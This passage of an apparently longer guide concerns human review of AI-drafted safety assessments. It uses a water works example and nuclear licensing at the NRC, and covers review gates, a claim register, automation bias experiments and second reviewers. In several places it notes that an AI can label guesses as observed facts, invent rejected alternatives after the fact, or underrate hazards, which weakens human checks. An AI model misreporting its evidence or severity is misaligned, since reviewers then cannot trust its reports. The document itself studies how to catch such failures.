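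The main drawback of gates is delay. If the right person takes three working days to get to each one, five gates add three weeks, while a single approval adds three days. Reviewers also have to remind themselves of the project at each gate. They may treat whatever passed an earlier gate as settled, which makes a mistake there harder to correct.

Some of the waiting is avoidable. Gunter's questions at these points are short, such as which unknown devices the operator recognises, and a technician can answer that by message in a few minutes. Dave similarly proposes handling some nuclear licensing questions through a "lightweight exchange" and others through a formal request for information. In the slides, Dave projects that this process would take 65% less time and up to 77% less labour, but a projection is weak evidence. The AI can also keep working on parts of the plant that don't depend on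 the open question.

Gates save reviewers' time more than writing time, so they are still useful if a model can rewrite a report overnight for a few dollars. A more serious objection to Gunter is that an expert who found a wrong scope at the end could then correct it and ask for a new report, whereas the same mistake was a disaster when a team needed five weeks to write one. But the new report wouldn't recover the hours that experts spent reviewing the old one. It might also differ in places that nobody asked the model to change, so reviewers couldn't assume that their earlier checks still held.

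For a small job, such as reassessing one replaced pump, a single approval may well be better, since there is little structure to get wrong and one person can keep all of it in mind. A larger assessment needs a final check as well as the earlier gates, because some contradictions only appear when somebody reads the parts together, as with the two pressure set-points in the human reliability test.

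### The claim register

To reopen a gate, the team has to know which findings relied on the part that was wrong. The claim register lists every draft finding with its source, how it is known, its status and its reviewer. A spreadsheet is enough for 120 findings.

The column for how a finding is known uses three labels from Gunter. An observed claim comes from direct evidence, such as a count or a text string in the recorded traffic. An inferred claim comes from combining evidence, such as concluding that a device is a workstation from how it behaves on the network. An assumed claim fills a gap with what is normal in the industry. Without these labels, the three tend to read alike in a finished report, so an engineer with a limited budget can't tell which repairs are based on evidence.

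Entries at the water works might look like this:

| Claim | Source | How known | Status | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator screen 4 sent commands to a chlorine controller | Traffic recording | Observed | Open | Control engineer |
| Device 117 is a data logger, because it reads from every controller and never sends a command | Traffic recording | Inferred | Accepted | Site technician |
| An operator is on site at night to hear the chlorine alarm | None; common at water works | Assumed | Rejected, because the site is empty after 10 p.m. | Shift supervisor |

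The labels are only useful if people check them, because the AI writes them too and can label a guess as observed. One rule is that an observed claim must cite a place in a file. If the reviewer can't find the evidence there, the label changes to assumed. Another rule is that a finding takes the weakest label among the claims it relies on. Suppose the AI observes that a low-level alarm is disconnected and assumes that the tank has no other alarm. The finding that the tank could run dry without warning is then labelled assumed.

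A correctly labelled observation is still unverified. Even if the AI read the recording accurately, the recording may be old or cover only part of the network.

The register is more useful with a column listing the other entries that each finding depends on. If the technician later discovers that device 117 was misidentified, the team can filter for every entry that relied on that identification. It also helps to record the alternative explanations the AI considered and why it rejected them, as Gunter recommends for every finding, so that a reviewer who disagrees can go straight to the weak step. These reasons need sources too, because a model can invent a list of rejected alternatives after the fact.

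The register should come with a list of work not done. Gunter's examples include a safety network that the assessors couldn't access and a decision not to probe devices. Without this list, a reader who finds no weaknesses recorded for the safety network could conclude that it has none.

The Energy Department seems to have reached a similar view after its trial of Everstar's tool. Nuclear News reports that one of the department's near-term priorities is a dedicated review tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies.

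### Grading review by consequence

A full check of one draft finding takes about three hours. The reviewer reads every cited source, looks for evidence against the finding and talks to someone who works with the equipment. Checking all 120 findings this way would take about 360 hours, and reviewers would spend many of those hours on findings that hardly matter, such as an outdated label on an office printer.

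The alternative is to match the depth of the check to the harm a finding describes.

| Consequence | Draft findings | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 3 hours | 60 hours |
| Medium | 40 | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Low | 60 | 15 minutes | 15 hours |
| All | 120 | | 115 hours |

This takes about a third of the time. In an hour, the reviewer can read the main sources and make one independent check. Fifteen minutes is enough to open the cited source and see whether it supports the claim. Regulators also use a graded approach, which NRC's *Efficiency in Motion* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists among the changes that reduced review effort.

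At the water works, 24 of the 30 false findings are in the high and medium groups, which get 100 of the 115 review hours. The team doesn't know this when it assigns the hours, but it can learn from its own results. Two in five medium findings are false, the same share as in the high group, but each gets only a third as much review time. If reviewers reject four of the first ten medium findings they check, the team should consider doubling the time for the rest of that group, which would add 30 hours.

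Grading the depth of review by severity is risky when the AI has set the severity, because its rating then determines how closely people check its work. Models can badly underrate hazards, as they did in the car-industry test.

Suppose three of the 60 low findings at the water works describe serious hazards that the AI underrated. The reviewer would spend a total of 45 minutes checking them instead of nine hours. The reviewer might confirm that each fault is real, but leave it marked low and put the repair at the bottom of the list.

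One common safeguard is to give a random sample of the low findings a full check. But with ten of the 60 in the sample, the chance of including at least one of the three is

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.43.

The sample would miss all three more often than not, and it would add 27.5 hours. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover that an AI often underrates hazards, but it doesn't reliably find a few specific underrated hazards.

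A better safeguard is for someone who knows the plant to sort all 120 findings before the review begins, using the list of worst consequences from gate 3 and without seeing the AI's ratings. This person judges only how bad it would be if each finding were true. At two minutes each, this takes four hours. Where the person and the AI disagree, the team uses the higher class. This class is provisional, and the final severity rating still comes after the team accepts the finding.

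Two minutes may not be enough to see that two minor faults are dangerous together, such as a weak password on a dosing pump and a broken chlorine alarm. A person can also underrate a hazard that has never occurred at the site. None of the 115 hours is spent looking for problems the AI missed, so the team has to set aside separate time for that. Otherwise, that search will be the first thing cut when the schedule slips.

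### Reviewer capacity

Suppose two people at the water works know the plant well enough to review the findings, and each can spare ten hours a week. The graded review then takes almost six weeks, and the full review takes 18. If the managers ordered a new draft of the same size every month, which the AI could easily produce, the reviewers would fall about 28 hours further behind each month even with the graded review. After a year the backlog would be about 340 hours, or 17 weeks of their review time.

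The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its reviews have become faster: by its own figures, the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant took 18 months instead of the planned 27, and Kairos Power's Hermes 2 took 10 months instead of 14. Graham reported that the agency's chief data officer credits AI, but AI is probably not the only cause. According to the NRC's slides, regulatory audits have shortened one kind of licence review, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) describes experiments and improvements that reduced review times without changing the substance of the evaluations.

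The Kemmerer review took a third less time than planned but used only 11% fewer resources than estimated, so reviewers still did most of the expected work, in fewer months. A schedule can be shorter because reviewers have less to do or because more of them work at once, which is possible only if the agency has enough staff.

The NRC's own tools mostly help staff find information. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes assistants for staff who review requests to run existing reactors at higher power. The assistants use selected documents and prewritten prompts to keep their answers traceable. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said in September that success would mean inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, without any loss in the quality or independence of decisions (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC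 to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). That goal is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether the reactor is safe after a reviewer finds the right information.

The NRC has fewer people to do that. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements, so the agency probably lost a lot of experience. It also expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed a planning tool to identify the critical gaps, and they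 have delayed that tool several times.

The remaining staff also have other work. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and asked how many staff hours the rulemakings were taking. FedScoop (2026) reported that senators at a budget hearing questioned the agency's fast-tracking of licences while attrition was high. A presidential order gives the NRC 18 months to make final decisions on reactor applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

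With a fixed deadline, more applications and fewer reviewers, the depth of each review is the easiest thing to cut, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. GAO's findings are about staffing and don't establish that reviews have become shallower. But they are a good reason for any operator to count its reviewers' hours before deciding how much the AI should write.

To stay within its 20 hours a week, the water works can narrow the scope to the chlorine and pumping systems, pay an outside engineer for a month, or have the AI merge findings that share a cause, so that 15 devices with the same old software become one entry. It can also extend the deadline, which is unpopular but often right. The worst option is to shorten every check until the total fits, because the register will look the same as if the reviewers had done the work properly.

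### The dispute over AI drafting

Some critics think that no arrangement of review gates makes AI drafting acceptable in nuclear licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make the most detailed case in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that developers have misunderstood the purpose of a safety analysis, which is to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks. The document is a record of that understanding. British rules, for example, require operators to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". A company that generates the document without doing the thinking meets this requirement only formally.

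Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that the drafts will save any work. They expect that properly checking convincing text with subtle errors, which is hard even for experts, would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a NASA review by Graydon and Lehman, which found no studies comparing the costs of different ways of producing safety arguments or testing how automation affects the people who supervise it. Graydon and Lehman warned that the change in the human's role "might set the human up to fail". AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and asks the federal government to prohibit any use of generative AI in that process.

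The U.S. Department of Energy and the developers see the documents as a bottleneck. In the department's announcement of the Everstar trial, Everstar's chief executive, Kevin Kong, presented the work as a way to speed up regulatory review and commercialisation. Nuclear Engineering International cites a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, which is part of the department's programme, estimating that drafting time and review cycles could be cut by up to 50%. Supporters also argue that AI can improve the documents. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Everstar's tool found missing and inconsistent information that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. This is plausible, since people are bad at noticing that a number on page 12 disagrees with one on page 180. Supporters would still keep experts involved, and the department wants them to refine and review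 the drafts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon, which are working together on licensing, speak of automating "aspects of the review process", Axios reported.

The critics' figures on accuracy are the weakest part of their case. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. Those models are long out of date, and answering trivia from memory is a different task from drafting with the plant's documents at hand. Accuracy on either task is also a different measure from the reliability of equipment such as a cooling pump. Their evidence on productivity, an early 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, is also dated and comes from another profession. But the supporters' 50% is an estimate of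 potential. None of these figures comes from timing a safety document from first draft to approval, including the checking, so it is still unknown whether AI saves work overall.

The argument about understanding is much stronger, because it still holds as models improve. More accurate drafts may even make the problem worse, since reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to study the plant's design. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether a generation in the nuclear industry that has only reviewed work, and never written it, will still be able to review. He is less pessimistic about work like this than about AI in control rooms, because engineers away from the controls have more time to think through the AI's output. But he insists that if people are to oversee a system, its designers must plan that role from the first day.

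The understanding argument justifies keeping some of the thinking away from the AI, which is why people should write the scope and the worst consequences themselves. It doesn't quite justify a ban. An operator that buys its safety analysis from a consultant can understand it just as little, and few people would ban consultants. A ban on generative AI throughout the permitting process would also cover tools that only help a reviewer find the right regulation.

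The Idaho National Laboratory slides in NRC's *AI For Permitting* recommend that experts imitate the regulator's questions when they check AI-generated results, and that they measure the error rates. At the last gate, an operator can ask its own engineers the same kind of questions with the document closed. At the water works, someone might ask why the chlorine limit is 4 milligrams per litre, what happens if the analyser fails at night, and which pump the town can't do without. If none of the engineers can answer, the assessment should fail the gate even if every sentence in it is correct.

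## Expert review that finds errors

At the findings gate, an engineer checks an existing answer rather than working one out. People who get an answer from a machine tend to check less, consider fewer alternatives and accept some mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Most of the experiments on this come from medicine and aviation. Few involve engineers or long documents, so each experiment's relevance depends on how closely it resembles a safety review.

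### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an engineer at the water works might check all 120 findings in the draft without noticing that it never mentions one of the chlorine tanks. An error of commission is accepting a wrong output despite available evidence against it. The engineer might accept a finding that an alarm is disconnected without opening last month's test record, which shows the alarm working.

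In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

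The aid still raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89. This makes automation bias hard to notice from inside an organisation, because the average improves while a new kind of error appears.

Complacency is a related problem. People monitor a system less closely when it has been working well, which is somewhat reasonable. If a draft is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer makes 19 checks that find nothing for each one that finds an error. After a few weeks the checks start to feel like a waste of time.

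A draft can also narrow the reviewer's search for other explanations and other hazards. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow and theorizes that it has four causes. The draft's categories shape what engineers think of as a hazard. Engineers spend most of their time checking the listed findings, because that work has a clear end, unlike a search for missing hazards. They doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI did not list it. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

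In Siddique's model these four effects multiply. If each reduced the number of missing hazards an engineer finds by a fifth, a figure used only for illustration, the engineer would find 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the missing hazards they would otherwise have found. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output, but this is his judgment and nobody has measured it.

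### Experiments with doctors

Medicine has the most controlled evidence, because researchers can give doctors a case with a known diagnosis and plant a wrong suggestion. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews this research for people who assess nuclear risks. In a 2003 experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, hospital residents read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when a system gave them deliberately wrong readings.

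Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger randomised study, published in 2023, with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. On their own they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it came with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Some explanations plainly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

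*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the drop was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

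The ten correct suggestions at the start should worry the water works. If its reviewers begin with the low-consequence findings, most of which are true, they will be less alert when they reach the serious ones, which are less reliable. Starting with the high-consequence findings takes no extra work and probably reduces this risk.

There is also evidence from ordinary practice, which is useful because an experiment can exaggerate the effect when doctors know that a careless answer won't hurt anyone. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients for whom electrocardiogram software reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them (9%). The doctors left 36 of these errors (about 40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment they shouldn't have had.

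These results all concern older kinds of software, but experiments with language models point the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three flawed ones was probably larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice but doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

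There is much less evidence from engineering. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had ChatGPT analyse the risks of four kinds of machinery, including motorised gates and printing presses. After rounds of expert feedback, the analyses agreed completely with known answers from existing case studies, and the model also suggested some extra scenarios. An expert can evidently steer a model to a good result, but a reviewer at a real plant has no such answers to compare the draft with.

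### Reviews that take months

Doctors in these experiments had a few minutes for each case. A nuclear safety review can take months, so it seems reasonable to expect its reviewers to catch more errors. Stein partly agrees. Several people usually look at the same material, and they have to write down their reasons, which forces them to engage with the evidence unless they copy the AI's reasoning.

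But Stein argues that slow review has its own risks. One is habituation, in which reviewers who have used a reliable tool for months come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Another is offloading. Safety submissions are too long for most people to hold in their heads, so reviewers are tempted to let the AI check whether a submission is complete and to accept its answer. Staff who stop doing routine analyses by hand may also lose the skill they need to notice the AI's mistakes. Finally, responsibility can spread across a team until each member assumes somebody else has checked. Stein worries most about a tool that is good enough to trust, because an organisation would soon drop one that was often wrong. He thinks organisations should ask whether anyone will catch the AI's errors when it makes them.

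Offloading is the best supported of these risks, since Skitka's students stopped noticing events that the aid did not announce. The Pakistani trial also suggests that a little more time is not enough protection. Its doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, close to the 15 minutes that the water works allows for a low-consequence finding, and they could consult other sources.

The evidence for habituation is indirect. The radiologists seem to have developed trust after ten correct suggestions, but these experiments lasted hours at most. None followed the same reviewers for a year or two to see whether their checking got worse.

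The evidence for skill loss is the weakest. Stein mentions the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice disturbed the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew did not recover the aircraft manually. He warns against attributing the crash to automation bias alone. Analysing a cooling system is also a different kind of skill from flying by hand, and it may fade more slowly.

Stein's main example for organisations is the US Patriot missile system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system, which training had not done enough to discourage. The crews had only moments to decide, unlike a regulator's staff, but both form their habits over a long time.

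Stein is warning about a practice that is still new, and most of his argument is prediction. He is also writing about AI that helps people review safety evidence, whereas at the water works an AI wrote the assessment. This probably makes the problem worse there, because the reviewers have no human author to question.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Stein recommends that a qualified person form a view on questions that matter to safety before seeing what the AI concluded. At the water works, this would cover the 20 high-consequence findings. A colleague turns each finding into a neutral question and collects the relevant files. If the draft reports that the low-level alarm on tank 3 is disconnected, the colleague asks the reviewer only what would warn an operator that the tank was running dry. The reviewer writes down an answer and then opens the finding. If this adds an hour to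 each check, it adds 20 hours in total, which is one week of the two reviewers' time.

The direct evidence for having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and doctors who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. The group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better than the other group on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

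This doesn't settle the matter for safety reviews, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right, so doctors who relied on it mostly benefited. Judging first is meant to protect a reviewer when the AI is wrong, and a fair test would need to include wrong advice. Even if judging first doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment, the written answer records what the reviewer thought before reading the draft, so the team can see where the reviewer and the draft disagreed.

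Siddique compares several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. When they analyse the plant separately and a lead analyst combines the results, only one of his four causes of narrowing remains, the pressure to work faster. When a person goes first and then asks the AI for gaps, the person may still drop a good finding because the AI's output doesn't support it. These conclusions follow from his model's assumptions, and an experiment might not confirm them.

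More fundamentally, judging first can't uncover a hazard missing from the AI's list, because the questions come from that list.

### Searching for what the draft left out

To look for omissions in the draft, the shift supervisor and a technician at the water works could spend half a day walking round the chlorine and pumping systems before they read it. They would take the list of worst consequences with them and write down whatever worries them.

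The overlap between their list and the draft gives a rough estimate of how many problems are still missing. Suppose their independent search finds 12 real problems, and 10 of them, or five-sixths, are also in the draft. If the draft's 90 true findings are five-sixths of the total, there are about 108 problems at the works, and the AI missed about 18. Their search found two of these, which leaves about 16.

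An estimate based on only 12 problems could be far from the real number. The real number is probably higher, because the AI and the technician are both likely to find an obvious problem, such as a rusty pipe by the door, and to miss a subtle one. Even a rough estimate can still help a manager decide whether another half day is worthwhile.

### Source links, explanations and practice

Source links make a draft quicker to check, but an explanation is only more text from the same model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which the AI's prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the model raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

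Written reasoning from language models has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the step-by-step reasoning led to the best performance, and that the ranked list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, added reasoning did not undo the harm from a biased model. Perhaps reasoning helps when the model is mostly right and a careful reader can spot an occasional weak step, but helps less when its reasoning consistently supports the wrong answer.

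A link to good evidence helps only if the reviewer opens it. The students in Skitka's study had gauges they knew were always right, but still followed the aid's wrong advice about two times in three. The water works could require reviewers to copy the relevant value from the source into the claim register and briefly note what it is for. This takes a minute and is hard to do without reading the page.

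Reminders are less effective. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify the aid's advice and showed some the word "Verify" with every message. Neither had any effect. Students who learned about errors of commission and omission followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the normal training. But they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce, so the training seems to reduce only errors of commission. In aviation, according to Stein, practice with deliberate failures of the automation works better than a warning that failures can happen. Seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed in a draft, can give reviewers the same kind of practice.

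Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI advice. People who received both explanations and feedback on the outcomes tended to do better with the AI than either did alone, but the combination did worse when people received explanations without feedback. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, giving feedback takes little effort when a technician opens a cabinet and settles a question, because one message can tell the engineer who ruled on it what the technician found.

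Stein's last remedy is to do some of the work without AI on a regular schedule. The water works could have its engineers assess one pumping station a year from the drawings, then compare their assessment with an AI draft for the same station. This maintains the engineers' skills and adds to the evidence on what the AI misses. It requires the water works to keep its drawings, analysis tools and manual procedures in a form that people can use. Once a year is a guess, because nobody seems to have tested how often such practice is necessary.

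### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer at the water works catches 80% of the false findings. This reviewer rejects 24 of the 30 and accepts 6. A second reviewer can reduce the number accepted further, but how far depends on whether they judge the findings independently.

| Arrangement | Share of the remaining 6 caught | False findings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | | 6 |
| Second reviewer, working independently | 80% | 1.2 |
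| Second reviewer, who has seen the first verdict | 30% | 4.2 |

The independent reviewer catches 4.8 more false findings, compared with 1.8 for the reviewer who has seen the first verdict, although the paperwork has two signatures in both cases.

The 30% is an assumption, but experiments support the idea that a second person often adds little. In Skitka's second experiment, later published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone, whether the aid was silent or wrong. In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When each partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as much as people working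 alone, and the pair did better than one person. Feeling personally accountable had a similar effect on the airline pilots that Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied.

These were monitoring tasks that lasted about an hour and mostly involved pressing buttons in time. Two engineers who read the same finding a week apart may behave differently. But engineers are probably more tempted to rely on a colleague when the colleague is senior and the document is 200 pages long.

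The figure of 1.2 is also optimistic, because it is right only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch the errors that the first one missed as any others. Suppose 20 of the 30 false findings are easy and a reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 10 are hard and a reviewer catches half. One reviewer still catches 80% overall and accepts six, but five of those six are hard, and a second reviewer with the same knowledge catches only half of those five. Together the two accept about 2.6 false findings, about twice as many as the simple calculation suggests, even though they work separately. Two people with different knowledge, such as a control engineer and a shift supervisor, should do better, because a finding that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

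The starting figure of 80% may also be too high. At the 60% the Swedish doctors achieved, one reviewer would accept 12 false findings, and a second independent reviewer would reduce this to 4.8.

If either reviewer can reject a finding, adding a second reviewer also increases the number of true findings that the team wrongly rejects. If each reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the 90 true findings, that number rises from 4.5 to almost 9. A disagreement between reviewers should therefore lead to a closer check rather than count as a rejection.

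Having a second reviewer check only the 20 high-consequence findings takes another 60 hours, or three weeks of the two reviewers' time, and cuts the expected number of false findings accepted from 1.6 to about 0.3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the repairs cost. It probably is if one of the repairs would shut down the main pumping station for two days.

### A second AI as the checker

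A second AI could do the same job in minutes. If it catches 80% of the six false findings that the human reviewer accepts, 1.2 remain. If it shares most of the first AI's weaknesses and catches only 30%, 4.2 remain. A copy of the same model is likely to be closer to the second case. A model from another company may do better, except where the source documents are wrong.

The best evidence for an AI checker comes from a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average of ratings from three different language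 models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of showing ChatGPT's test accuracy.

The absence of a warning can itself cause automation bias. Suppose a checker at the water works flags 15 of the 30 false findings, and the engineer rejects all 15. The engineer also checks the unflagged findings less carefully and catches only 60% of the other 15 false ones, so six get through, as many as the engineer would have accepted without the checker. To avoid this, the engineer should record a verdict on each finding before seeing any warnings, then return to the findings where the checker disagrees.

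The checker should not see the engineer's verdict either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to ignore the doctor's answer and analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A model that has read the engineer's opinion tends to agree with it, and the engineer may then take this agreement as confirmation.

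An AI checker is most useful for comparing many documents and for suggesting hazards missing from both the draft and the engineers' list. Engineers lose a few minutes on a wrong suggestion, but if the checker wrongly reports that there are no problems, a fault may stay in place for years.

### When the AI is the better judge

All of this assumes that the human reviewer improves the result. Some people argue that once an AI judges better than the expert, the expert will mostly overrule correct findings, and the plant would be safer without the review. Quite a lot of evidence supports this view.

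In a 2024 trial with 50 US doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to a language model barely changed diagnostic scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Everett and colleagues built a collaborative system that helped doctors, but they still did no better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

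*AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines 1,955 comparisons from many experiments and finds that people with AI did better than people without it, by about half a standard deviation. That would put the average person with AI ahead of roughly 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied a lot between studies. An earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that the combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but that adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

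People can still improve on the answers of an AI that is more accurate than they are, at least on some tasks. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own and GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The pattern of answers was inconsistent with people simply copying the AI, so they must have contributed something of their own.

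The water works can estimate when its own reviewer would stop reducing mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of false findings and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Accepting all 120 findings in the current draft means 30 mistakes, while the reviewer leaves in 6 false findings and rejects 4.5 true ones, for a total of 10.5. If a better AI produced 120 findings with only 6 false ones, accepting them all would mean 6 mistakes, while the reviewer would leave in 1.2 false findings and reject 5.7 true ones, for a total of 6.9. This reviewer breaks even when about 6% of the draft's findings are false.

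Counting mistakes this way overstates the reviewer's value, because rejecting a real hazard usually does more harm than accepting a false one. At a plant where safety is the main concern, the reviewer might start doing more harm than good while false findings are still well above 6%.

The objection is therefore right about one kind of review, where an expert rules on each finding using the same documents as the AI. As models improve, such review will add less, and for some findings it may already do harm. But most of the experiments gave people and AI the same written information and compared their answers with a known solution. An engineer at a plant can learn things that no document contains, such as whether the alarm sounds when tested. And the independent search for missing hazards doesn't involve overruling the AI.

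The water works should make it harder to reject a serious finding than to question it. An engineer who doubts such a finding but has no evidence against it should mark it unresolved and send a technician to look at the equipment.

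## Checking findings against the plant and its live data

A draft finding that agrees with every document can still be wrong about the plant, so somebody has to check it against evidence that the AI didn't write. Ground truth is the evidence a team accepts as settling a question, such as a physical inspection or a recording of a product whose identity is certain. The right evidence depends on the question, but people tend to use whatever is easiest to get.

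### Testing one finding

Suppose a draft finding at the water works is that the low-level alarm on tank 3 is disconnected. The team should first work out what evidence would look different if the alarm were connected, because only that evidence can test the finding.

The wiring drawing shows the tank's low-level alarm connected, but it would show that even if an electrician had removed the wire last year. The control software lists the alarm as switched on, which means only that the software would react if a signal arrived. The alarm log has been empty for a year, which could mean either that the alarm is disconnected or that the tank never ran low.

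A technician opens the cabinet and finds the wire in place. This is much better evidence, although the float that triggers the alarm could still be stuck. The technician then moves the float to its low position by hand while a colleague in the control room waits for the alarm. If the alarm sounds, the finding is false. The test takes two people about 20 minutes, and they have to warn the shift supervisor so that nobody starts a pump in response.

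### What each kind of evidence can settle

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest for questions about the equipment's current state. An as-built drawing is a drawing updated to show what the builders actually installed. A passive network recording is a copy of the messages crossing a network, made without sending any.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
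|---|---|---|
| Design documents | What the designers intended | Whether anyone built it that way |
| As-built drawings | The layout when someone last updated the drawing | Later changes that nobody drew |
| Configuration files | A device's program and settings when someone saved the file | Whether the device still uses them, and whether the wiring matches |
| Passive network recordings | That a device sent certain messages during the recording | Anything about silent devices, other cables or messages nobody can decode |
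| Current sensor data | The value the control system is receiving | Whether the instrument is right |
| Laboratory comparison | Whether a device or its messages match a known product | How the plant has wired and configured the device |
| Physical inspection | What is there, how it is connected and whether it works when tested | The program inside a closed device, and what happened last month |

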